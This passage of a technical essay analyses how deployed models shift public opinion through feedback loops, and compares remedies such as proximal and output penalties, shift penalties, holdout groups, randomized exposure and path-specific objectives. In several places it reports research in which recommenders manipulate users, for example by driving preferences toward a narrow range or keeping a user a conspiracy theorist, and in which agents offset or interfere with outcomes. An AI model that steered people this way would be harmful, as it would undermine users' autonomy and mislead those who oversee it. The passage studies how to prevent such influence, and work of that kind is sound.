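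A cost that is not positive definite does not always lead to runaway opinion, because users also resist. Suppose opinion returns toward the inner belief at a rate k. To hold it at x, the platform has to recommend content that is k·x more extreme than the user's opinion, which makes the stage cost (2k² + D + P − 1)·x². With k = 0.5, the outcomes are:

| D + P | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The stage cost is positive definite, and opinion returns to its baseline |
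| Between 0.5 and 1 | Extreme opinions are rewarded, but moving users costs too much, so opinion still returns |
| Exactly 0.5 | No best policy exists |
| Below 0.5 | The platform can lower its cost without limit by holding opinion at ever more extreme positions |

At exactly 0.5, the platform does better the more slowly it lets an extreme opinion return to zero, but it loses the benefit if the opinion never returns. It can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best possible value of its objective without reaching it. Mariano and Frasca construct a two-topic example with the same problem.

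In another example, ten users discuss two topics. An optimal policy exists, but under it the users' average opinion on one topic grows exponentially. Adjusting for the users' inner beliefs does not stop this growth. In a further example, the equations for a steady policy of the usual form have no solution.

A user's opinion can keep growing more extreme even if the stage cost is never negative. In one example, the reward for engagement exactly cancels the penalties whenever the recommended content is a certain multiple, greater than 2, of the user's current opinion. The cost is then zero for every opinion, moderate or extreme, so always recommending that multiple is optimal by the platform's measure, even while opinions grow more extreme.

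Mariano and Frasca therefore use positive definiteness as a constraint when choosing weights. For many users and topics, they give a simple sufficient condition that compares the smallest penalty weights with the largest engagement weight. The condition is conservative because it uses these extremes, so one user with a high engagement weight can make it fail for the whole network.

Opinions in the model can grow without limit, whereas real survey answers must stay between 0% and 100%. The model's platform also knows every user's opinion and how users influence one another. The results are mathematical and do not estimate the weights of any real platform. The same researchers' earlier conference paper, *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), similarly found that, without the mismatch term, the design is stable under suitable weights but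 can become unstable when the platform rewards engagement too heavily. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) studies how to design recommendation policies with restricted structures, and finds that this optimization problem is not convex.

### A penalty for differing from the last model

A proximal penalty needs neither a baseline nor an estimate of the model's influence. Let F be the population's response, so that a report r leads to support F(r). Under squared loss, a developer who adds the penalty δ(r′ − r)² to ordinary retraining chooses the next report

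r′ = (F(r) + δ·r)/(1 + δ).

A stable report satisfies r′ = r. Substituting this into the formula gives F(r) = r, which is the condition for stability without the penalty. A proximal penalty therefore leaves every stable point unchanged, because the penalty is zero once the model has stopped changing.

The penalty does change how retraining behaves near a stable point. Each round multiplies a small gap between the report and the stable point by

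(F′ + δ)/(1 + δ),

where F′ is the slope of the response at that point. The gap shrinks if this number is between −1 and 1. A negative number means that the report jumps from one side of the stable point to the other.

| Example | F′, the multiplier without a penalty | Multiplier with δ = 1 | Multiplier with δ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three navigation apps | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.78 |
| Standard running example | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
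| Middle stable point of the S-shaped example | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.06 |

With the penalty, the navigation apps' forecasts converge quickly instead of swinging more and more widely. When δ = 1, each app moves halfway from its old forecast to the new data, which is the remedy described earlier. The same penalty ends the oscillation in the reversion example, in which supporters of a sure winner stay home. With a baseline of 95%, the reports settle near 79%.

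When F′ is above 1, a proximal penalty can slow the growth of the gap but can't stop it. The multiplier minus 1 is (F′ − 1)/(1 + δ), which is positive for every δ. In the S-shaped example, a first report of 48% takes support past 90% after 10 reports without a penalty and after 17 with δ = 1. Support ends up in the same place either way, though the extra time could help if someone notices the drift and intervenes.

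If people adopt their shifted views as their new baseline, a proximal penalty can make a permanent shift larger, because it keeps the original exaggeration in use for longer. Without a penalty, as described earlier, a first report of 80% leaves support at 68% for good. With δ = 1, the next report is 74%, halfway between the survey result and the old report. That report and later ones raise support further, until it settles at 71.4%.

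Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, found that proximal penalties reduce the variation between rounds when developers train on samples. With a fixed sample size, ordinary retraining never settles exactly, because each new sample moves the model again. If every survey in the running example has 1,000 respondents, the report keeps varying around 60% with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A penalty of δ = 1 reduces this to 1.1 points, and δ = 9 reduces it to 0.5. Kabra and Patel prove that for a simple linear response, the variation disappears if the developer strengthens the penalty every round.

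Convergence is slow under their schedule, in which δ grows by 1 each round. In the running example, a report that starts 20 points too high is still 2.2 points too high after 10 rounds, compared with 0.002 points for ordinary retraining without sampling noise. The reports are identical to those of the developer described earlier who trains on all past surveys, because both methods give each new survey less weight.

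Training a language model on human feedback often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually an earlier checkpoint. If the developer keeps the same checkpoint as the reference through all later rounds, this is an output penalty. If each new model becomes the reference for the next one, it is a proximal penalty, and the small changes it allows can add up.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes a related problem for several AI models that learn from one another. If each model's reference is an average of the other models' current behavior, the reference moves with them, so nothing anchors the group. Once all the updating models give the same answer with certainty, they can stay at that answer, whichever it is. Roe and colleagues' experiment on repeated preference training is consistent with the idea that a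 fixed anchor helps, since restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly stopped the trait from growing. But their method changed both the reference and the starting point of training, so it did not test the effect of the reference alone.

### A penalty for leaving a fixed reference

An output penalty can move or remove stable points, because its cost remains even after the model has stopped changing. With the penalty δ(r − 0.6)², ordinary retraining chooses the report

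r′ = (F(r) + 0.6·δ)/(1 + δ).

In the S-shaped example, retraining then settles as follows:

| δ | Final report | Final support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% or 91%, depending on the first report | 14% or 91% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 89% |
| 1 | 70% | 79% |
| 5 | 62% | 70% |
| Very large | 60% | 67% |

The resting point at 14% disappears when δ is above about 0.2. Even a weak output penalty can therefore stop the first report from determining which side wins, which a proximal penalty could not do at any strength.

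The penalty is much less effective at keeping support near 60%. With δ = 1, support still ends near 79%, while the model reports only about 70%. A stronger penalty holds the report at 60%, but that report raises support to 67%. To keep support at 60%, the model would have to report 55%, and the developer would need to know the response F to find this number.

Each survey will show that the model understates support by up to about 9 points. A developer who doesn't know about the feedback may treat this gap as an error and weaken the penalty, which would move support back toward 91%.

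In the standard running example, the same penalty leaves the stable report at 60% because the reference equals the stable point. It only speeds up convergence. With δ = 1, each round multiplies the gap to the stable point by 0.2 instead of 0.4. If the reference is instead 50%, as it is for a ridge penalty that discourages all deviations from an even split, then with δ = 1 the report settles at 53.8% and support at 57.5%, so the penalty itself moves opinion away from the baseline.

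For an influence-aware learner in the running example, an output penalty of strength δ with its reference at 60% gives the same report as a shift penalty with λ = δ/a². At a = 0.4, for example, δ = 0.8 is equivalent to λ = 5. The output penalty has the advantage that the developer can calculate it without measuring opinion. But the two penalties agree only because a report of 60% leaves opinion unchanged in this example, which is not true in the S-shaped one.

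### Tuning a penalty to reach the optimum

Hardt's ridge penalty, described earlier, makes retraining converge under strong influence, but it also moves the resting point. Kabra and Patel prove that in a simple linear model, a ridge penalty of the right strength moves the resting point of ordinary retraining exactly onto the performative optimum.

The result applies to the earlier example in which the spread of outcomes grows with the prediction, where the stable model predicts 10 and the optimal one predicts 5. Adding half the squared prediction to the training loss (a penalty strength of 1) makes the developer choose the average outcome divided by 2, so the next model predicts 5. The developer reaches the optimum without anticipating the population's response at each round.

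But choosing the strength of the penalty requires knowing how outcomes respond to predictions. The formula for the strength depends on how the average and spread of the outcomes change with the prediction, and on what they would be for a prediction of zero. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that developers would need good approximations of these numbers, and leave a method for estimating the penalty during training to future work.

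In the running example, the same approach would increase the shift. A ridge penalty δ toward 50% gives a resting point of

m = (1 − a)·b/(1 + δ − a).

This equals the optimal report, (1 − a)·b/(1 − 2a), when δ = −a. At a = 0.4, the tuned "penalty" is −0.4, which is a reward for extreme reports. With this reward, ordinary retraining leads to a report of 80% instead of 60%, and support rises to 68%. The sign differs from the previous example because extreme reports make people's answers more uniform, whereas higher predictions in that example made outcomes more variable. A developer who tunes regularization to minimize the loss after deployment could introduce steering without intending to.

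### Penalties that grow with the model's influence

*Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2026) uses a different standard for the best penalty. It evaluates the final model on the population as it would be if the deployed model always predicted zero. This removes any benefit from making people easier to predict. The theory covers linear regression in which the model's influence adds to a fixed signal, much as in Hardt's model.

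Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it 4 minutes of watch time, and each predicted minute adds half a minute to the actual watch time. Ordinary retraining settles at a prediction of 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 minutes. With a ridge penalty of 0.5, retraining settles at 4/(1 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 4 minutes, the watch time the video's quality alone would earn. The best penalty cancels the influence of the prediction, so it equals the strength of that influence. If the influence were negative, the best penalty would also be negative.

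The penalty recovers the signal but does not return viewers to their original behavior. When the model predicts 4 minutes, people watch for 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 minutes. This is closer to 4 than the 8 minutes they would watch under ordinary retraining, but the prediction is 2 minutes too low for the viewers who receive it.

With many features, the best penalty is proportional to the average strength of the influence, provided the developer has plenty of data and the influence is small. A single penalty cannot fully correct influences that differ between features. If the features are uncorrelated, the remaining error is approximately the variance of those influences. For two equally important features with influences of 0.2 and 0.6, the best penalty is about 0.4, which is too strong for the first feature and too weak for the second.

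The rule can reverse when the model has more features than training examples. A ridge penalty then also limits how closely the model fits random noise. The best penalty still rises as influence on the useful features strengthens if noise is low, but it falls if noise is high. Cyffers and colleagues calculate that when features vastly outnumber examples, the reversal occurs at a noise variance of about half the signal variance.

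They found the same pattern in tests on real datasets. With 4,000 examples per round, the best penalty rose with the strength of influence for both house prices and law students' grades. With only 100 examples of the grades, the best penalty fell as influence grew. In a test with a neural network that predicted credit problems, the best penalty again rose with influence, and regularization reduced the loss of accuracy. The researchers had to simulate the influence in all these tests because no available dataset contained a real performative shift.

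*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, by Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), suggests why regularization can also help in classification. They assume that people in the unfavored class, such as rejected loan applicants, change their features in ways that make them harder to classify correctly. Minimizing the performative risk is then equivalent to training against an adversary who shifts the data, and methods for this kind of training often resemble regularization. The performative risk is also convex in their setting, however strongly people respond. This does not apply to the running example, where a stronger response makes opinion easier to predict.

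The best ridge penalty therefore depends on the population used to score the model. In the running example, a developer who scores the model on the population it has influenced should choose δ = −0.4, which leads to a report of 80%. Under the standard of Cyffers and colleagues, the best value is +0.4, which leads to a report of 56%. This equals the support that would follow a report of 50%, because a zero prediction in this model means announcing an even split rather than saying nothing. Retraining without a penalty would leave support at 60%, but neither of these penalties does.

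## When does such a penalty protect the wrong state, and what are the alternatives?

A shift penalty keeps opinion close to a baseline, so it helps people only if that baseline is worth keeping. The calculations so far used a baseline of 60%, the share of people who would hold the view without the model. A real developer can't observe this number once the public has heard the report, and may choose a baseline that is easier to measure, such as opinion in the previous round or opinion before deployment.

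### Three baselines

Opinion in the previous round is the easiest baseline to measure, but it makes the penalty zero at every stable point, good or bad, because opinion has stopped moving there. In the S-shaped example, the penalty is zero at both 14% and 91% support.

A quadratic penalty is also small for slow drift. If a learner shifts opinion by S in n equal steps, the penalty is (S/n)² for each step, or S²/n in total. With λ = 5, raising support from 60% to 68% in one round adds a penalty of 5 × 0.08² = 0.032, four times the 0.008 by which the shift lowers the loss in each round. Spreading the shift over ten rounds reduces the total penalty to 0.0032.

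A learner can drift this way without planning ahead. With λ = 5, an influence-aware learner that considers only the current round reports 64% in the first round, 67.2% in the second and 77.9% in the tenth. It ends up at 80%, as it would without a penalty.

A penalty on the absolute shift would add up to the same total for many small steps as for one large one. But it would also keep opinion wherever it already was. At λ = 0.2, the learner in the running example has no reason to move away from any report between 60% and 100%.

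Opinion before deployment is a fixed baseline, so small steps add up. The drawback is that the penalty also resists changes people would have made by themselves. Suppose events raise the share who would hold the view without the model from 60% to 70%. With λ = 5, an influence-aware learner ends up as follows:

| Baseline for the penalty | Final report | Final support |
|---|---|---|
| Previous round | 100% | 82% |
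| Before deployment (60%) | 58% | 65.2% |
| Without the model (70%) | 78% | 73.2% |

With the pre-deployment baseline, the learner understates support by 7 points and so holds people back from a view they would have reached without it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call this kind of behavior "interference". In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalized for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

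Using opinion without the model as the baseline gives the best result in the table, but the developer has to estimate that opinion. In the running example, a report of 80% and support of 68% imply a baseline of 60% if the influence strength a is 0.4. A developer who wrongly believes that a is 0.3 would estimate 62.9%, and one who believes it is 0.5 would estimate 56%. The estimate becomes harder once people have adopted their shifted views as their own. There may also be no single correct baseline, because chance events could have taken opinion in several directions. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, therefore uses the distribution of outcomes without the agent as its baseline.

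### A baseline taken too late

Developers might not add a penalty until they notice a problem. Suppose a report of 80% has already raised support to 68%, and the developer makes 68% the baseline. An influence-aware learner then keeps reporting 80% at any λ, because this report has the lowest loss and incurs no penalty.

Ordinary retraining would have returned the report to 60%, but a penalty with a reference chosen late can prevent that too. If the developer adds an output penalty with δ = 1 and uses the current report of 80% as the reference, retraining stops with the report at 72.5% and support at 65%.

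The effect is much worse after lock-in. In the S-shaped example, ordinary retraining escapes from 14% support once about 88% of people would hold the view without the model. With an output penalty of δ = 1 and a reference of 14%, support reaches only 24% even if everyone would hold the view without the model. Similarly, with a shift penalty of λ = 1 and a baseline of 14%, an influence-aware learner reports 11% and keeps support at 21%. Without the penalty, it would report 100%, and everyone would hold the view.

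*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes the same problem for a system that serves a person's initial preferences. In its example, the system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants more conspiracy content. If the developer records Bob's preferences only after this has happened, the policy that best satisfies them is to keep him a conspiracy theorist and draw him back if he changes his mind. Asking Bob again later may not help, because he may still say he wants more.

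### Changes that an average hides

A penalty on average opinion alone can miss a loss of variety, even when its baseline is correct. In the earlier example with five people, a single answer of 60 leaves the average at 60 but reduces the variance to 36% of its original value, so the penalty is zero. A penalty on the distance between the old and new distributions would detect the change, because the five people have moved by 9.6 points on average.

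Other measures also miss things. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender designed to keep opinions from splitting into clusters. It takes into account people up to d steps away in each user's social network. Increasing d reduces the number of clusters but moves the content further from users' own opinions, which the researchers count as lower satisfaction.

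Their clustering score compares each user's distance from their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other cluster. The score depends only on the ratio of these distances, so it would not change if everyone moved 40% of the way toward the same answer. A developer who wants to preserve variety would therefore need to measure the spread of opinion as well as its average and clusters.

### Penalizing shifts in a simulated recommender

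Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made the most complete attempt to build such a penalty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted platforms to be able to predict, before deploying a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences.

Preferences are hidden, but platforms record which items they showed and which ones users chose. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from this history. They assumed a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, so they could check the network's estimates against the choices users made. The trained network can simulate a user step by step under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

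To decide which changes to penalize, they defined two "safe shifts". One is no shift, so the baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the natural shift, which is how preferences would change if a recommender chose content at random. Their training objective gives equal weight to the value of the recommended items under the preferences the recommender has induced, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have after a natural shift.

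They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. A myopic recommender considered only the next choice, while a long-horizon one used reinforcement learning to maximize value over a whole series of recommendations. The table gives the average total value of the recommendations:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
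|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement (the first column) by driving users toward a narrow range of preferences. Users with their initial preferences would have found its recommendations worthless. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty kept the long-horizon recommender's users much closer to both baselines, but reduced its engagement by about 30%.

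The penalized long-horizon recommender was trained to maximize the same three values that make up its high sum, so that sum is not independent evidence of success. A version trained entirely on the neural network's simulated users provides stronger evidence. It still scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized version trained the same way. The network ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalized version's score at 7.17, so a platform that relied on the network would have underestimated the harm.

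The researchers acknowledge that real users are more complex than simulated ones, that they designed the simulation to make manipulation advantageous, and that a real platform would have to specify how people choose. They also note that the list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty discourages some harmless changes. There appears to be no published test of the method on real users.

A random recommender also only roughly approximates having no recommender. In Rossi and colleagues' model of a news reader, described earlier, a random mix of articles moves a reader's view from its original 0.3 to about 0.15.

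Carroll and colleagues also address baselines taken after earlier recommenders have already changed users. A second network estimates users' original preferences from their later behavior, and a third simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. A platform cannot check these estimates directly, because the training data never show what the same users would have done under another recommender. The researchers also did not study repeated retraining, so their results do not show where the loop would settle.

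### Keeping some people unexposed

Instead of estimating what opinion would be without the model, a developer can keep a group of people away from the model and observe their opinions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this approach for medical risk scores. Doctors treat patients with high scores, which lowers their risk. A new score trained on those patients would underestimate how dangerous their condition is without treatment. Under the proposal, doctors treat a randomly chosen holdout group without seeing a score, and the developer trains the next score only on that group.

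A stable score would not solve this problem. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and doctors adjust the treatment to the score. A score of 30% might be stable because doctors respond to it with a milder treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is correct, but the patient should have received more treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how large the holdout group should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. If the group is too small, the next score is inaccurate, and if it is too large, too many women miss the benefit of the score. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%. A second method gave about 13,300 with almost the same number of expected cases, so the exact size matters little. They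 used synthetic data for part of this calculation because the original records were not public.

They also prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost of inaccurate and withheld scores grows more slowly than the population if developers use holdout groups and update often enough. If developers never update the score, or train on patients whose doctors used it, the cost grows at least in proportion to the population. They argue that refusing to use a holdout group can be the less ethical choice, because everyone then receives worse predictions.

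When a model measures opinion, training it only on a holdout group removes the stable points that the feedback loop creates. In the S-shaped example, 60% of the group express support, so the next reported figure is 60% whatever the last one was. If people's own views change, the group's answers change too, unlike a fixed reference. But reporting 60% still raises support among everyone else to 67%.

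The method works less well the more the model indirectly influences the holdout group. People in the group may talk to users of the model or read text the model helped write. If they take half their view from the exposed public and half from the 60% baseline, the model settles at reporting 70% support, and support among the exposed public rises to 79%. Doctors could cause a similar problem by learning how the score works and applying what they learn to holdout patients. A chatbot company would face a further problem, because people in its holdout group could use a competitor's chatbot.

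Using protected human data, such as text from before the model's deployment, doesn't require anyone to go without the model. If such data make up a share h of each training set, they have the same effect on the stable points as an output penalty with δ = h/(1 − h). In the S-shaped example, the stable point at 14% disappears if slightly more than a sixth of the training data are protected and all the protected data show 60% support. If half of the training data are protected, retraining settles at the same 70% and 79% as with the partly influenced holdout group.

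The drawback is that old data do not reflect later changes in people's views. Suppose half of the training data always show 60% support, while the support that would exist without the model rises to 70%. In the standard running example, the report then settles at 63.8% and support at 67.5%. Fresh data would solve this only if the model had not influenced the people who supplied them.

### Randomized exposure

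Randomly varying what people see, as in the test suggested earlier for the S-shaped example, provides the estimate of influence that a shift penalty needs, but it does not move any stable point.

Such experiments are feasible on a large scale. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix recommended one category more often, such as films rather than television series.

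Developers may not need a new experiment. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) uses the randomness already in many algorithms. The platform records what it showed, what it could have shown instead and the relative probability of each. A language model's word probabilities supply this information. The method estimates the average effect of showing one item instead of another, which may differ from the effect of using a model for months.

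A temporary experiment can become part of the feedback loop and have lasting effects on the people in it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a short-video platform promoted a category of content for a limited time. Users watched more during the promotion, and the increase continued after it ended. The study examines how the recommender had learned from users' reactions to the promoted videos.

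Small experiments can also mispredict the effects of a full launch. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that most users stay on the old model during a test, and their behavior continues to shape what is popular, what creators make and what future models learn. Randomizing whole towns or communities would capture more of these effects than randomizing individuals, but it would expose many more people to the new model.

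*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a developer can learn by exposing only a sample of users at first. For example, a navigation company might test new route predictions in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. The paper bounds the error of the full release using the share of the sample who change their behavior. In the worst case, the sample makes the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. The bound loosens as more people respond, so a developer can learn less reliably from people when its model changes them more.

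### Removing the reward for changing people

A developer can exclude from the objective any improvement that a model achieves by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate states", such as political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and for which a good outcome is hard to define. The model receives credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate state.

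They illustrate the idea with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. Under the new objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

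In the running example, the learner would score every report against an opinion that does not depend on the report, and the best report would simply match that opinion. The developer can choose this opinion in several ways:

- simulate what people would think under a trusted default model;
- assume a rule for how opinion changes naturally;
- use a recorded value.

The choice of recorded value determines the stable points. If the developer uses the latest survey, the method is identical to ordinary retraining, so support in the S-shaped example still ends at 91%. If the developer uses the level of support without the model's influence, the report stays at 60% and support ends at 67%, as it does with an uninfluenced holdout group.

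Farquhar and colleagues tested all three approaches in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender. Each reduced the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Simulating a default model worked slightly better than the other two. But none of them stopped the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random.

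The method is therefore safe only if a model that has no incentive to change people is unlikely to harm them by accident. The researchers call this property stability, which is different from performative stability, and say it is hard to prove. They suggest political beliefs may have it, since many things already influence people's views. The S-shaped example does not have it. Developers also need a causal model of how people respond, because experiments alone generally cannot identify the required effects over more than one step.

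### When the change is an improvement

One objection to all these methods is that some influence is good. Suppose 60% of people believe a falsehood, and a model persuades a third of them to stop believing it, which reduces the share to 40%. If λ = 5 and the baseline is what people would believe without the model, the penalty is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 in every round that the correction lasts. The learner could avoid this penalty by letting the falsehood return.

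Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt so that it breaks, because it would have broken without the agent. They avoid this with a stepwise baseline, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the latest step. The penalty then applies to each change only once. Because some effects appear later, the comparison also has to simulate what happens after that step.

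Some offsetting is desirable, though. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. A stepwise baseline gives the agent no credit for closing the door. Similarly, a model that had misled people would get no credit for correcting its mistake. They also warn that doing nothing is not always safe, as when an agent is driving on a highway.

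One reply to the objection is that a penalty discourages changes without forbidding them. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent should be willing to break eggs for an omelette but not to break a vase for a slightly shorter route. A penalty of the right size allows the first and prevents the second, but only if the objective also rewards the benefit. The loss in the running example does not reward correcting a falsehood, so the developer would have to add that reward.

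That gives the developer more power over what people believe. Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate between an "appraisal" view, that performativity can be useful, and a "mitigation" view, that it should be counteracted. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither satisfactory: appraisal may let values shape models in ways that make them less credible, and mitigation may give up benefits.

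Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose allowing influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A policy passes this test if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. A tutor could pass if students would value the lessons both before and after learning from them. The conspiracy recommender fails because it is worse than doing nothing according to Bob's original preferences. But the test can be so strict that only doing nothing passes. The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious. For example, using people's natural development as the baseline gives up the chance for AI to help them develop better than they would on their own.

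With no reward for changing people and no shift penalty, a model can correct a falsehood without scoring worse on its objective. But the developer would still have to monitor people's opinions for harmful side effects.

For some factual questions, the developer could exempt from the penalty shifts that bring opinion closer to independent measurements. If people overestimate how late their buses are, records of arrival times can show whether a model's influence has made their beliefs more accurate. No such measurements exist for whether a city should spend more on buses or roads, so an exemption there would protect whichever answer the developer preferred.
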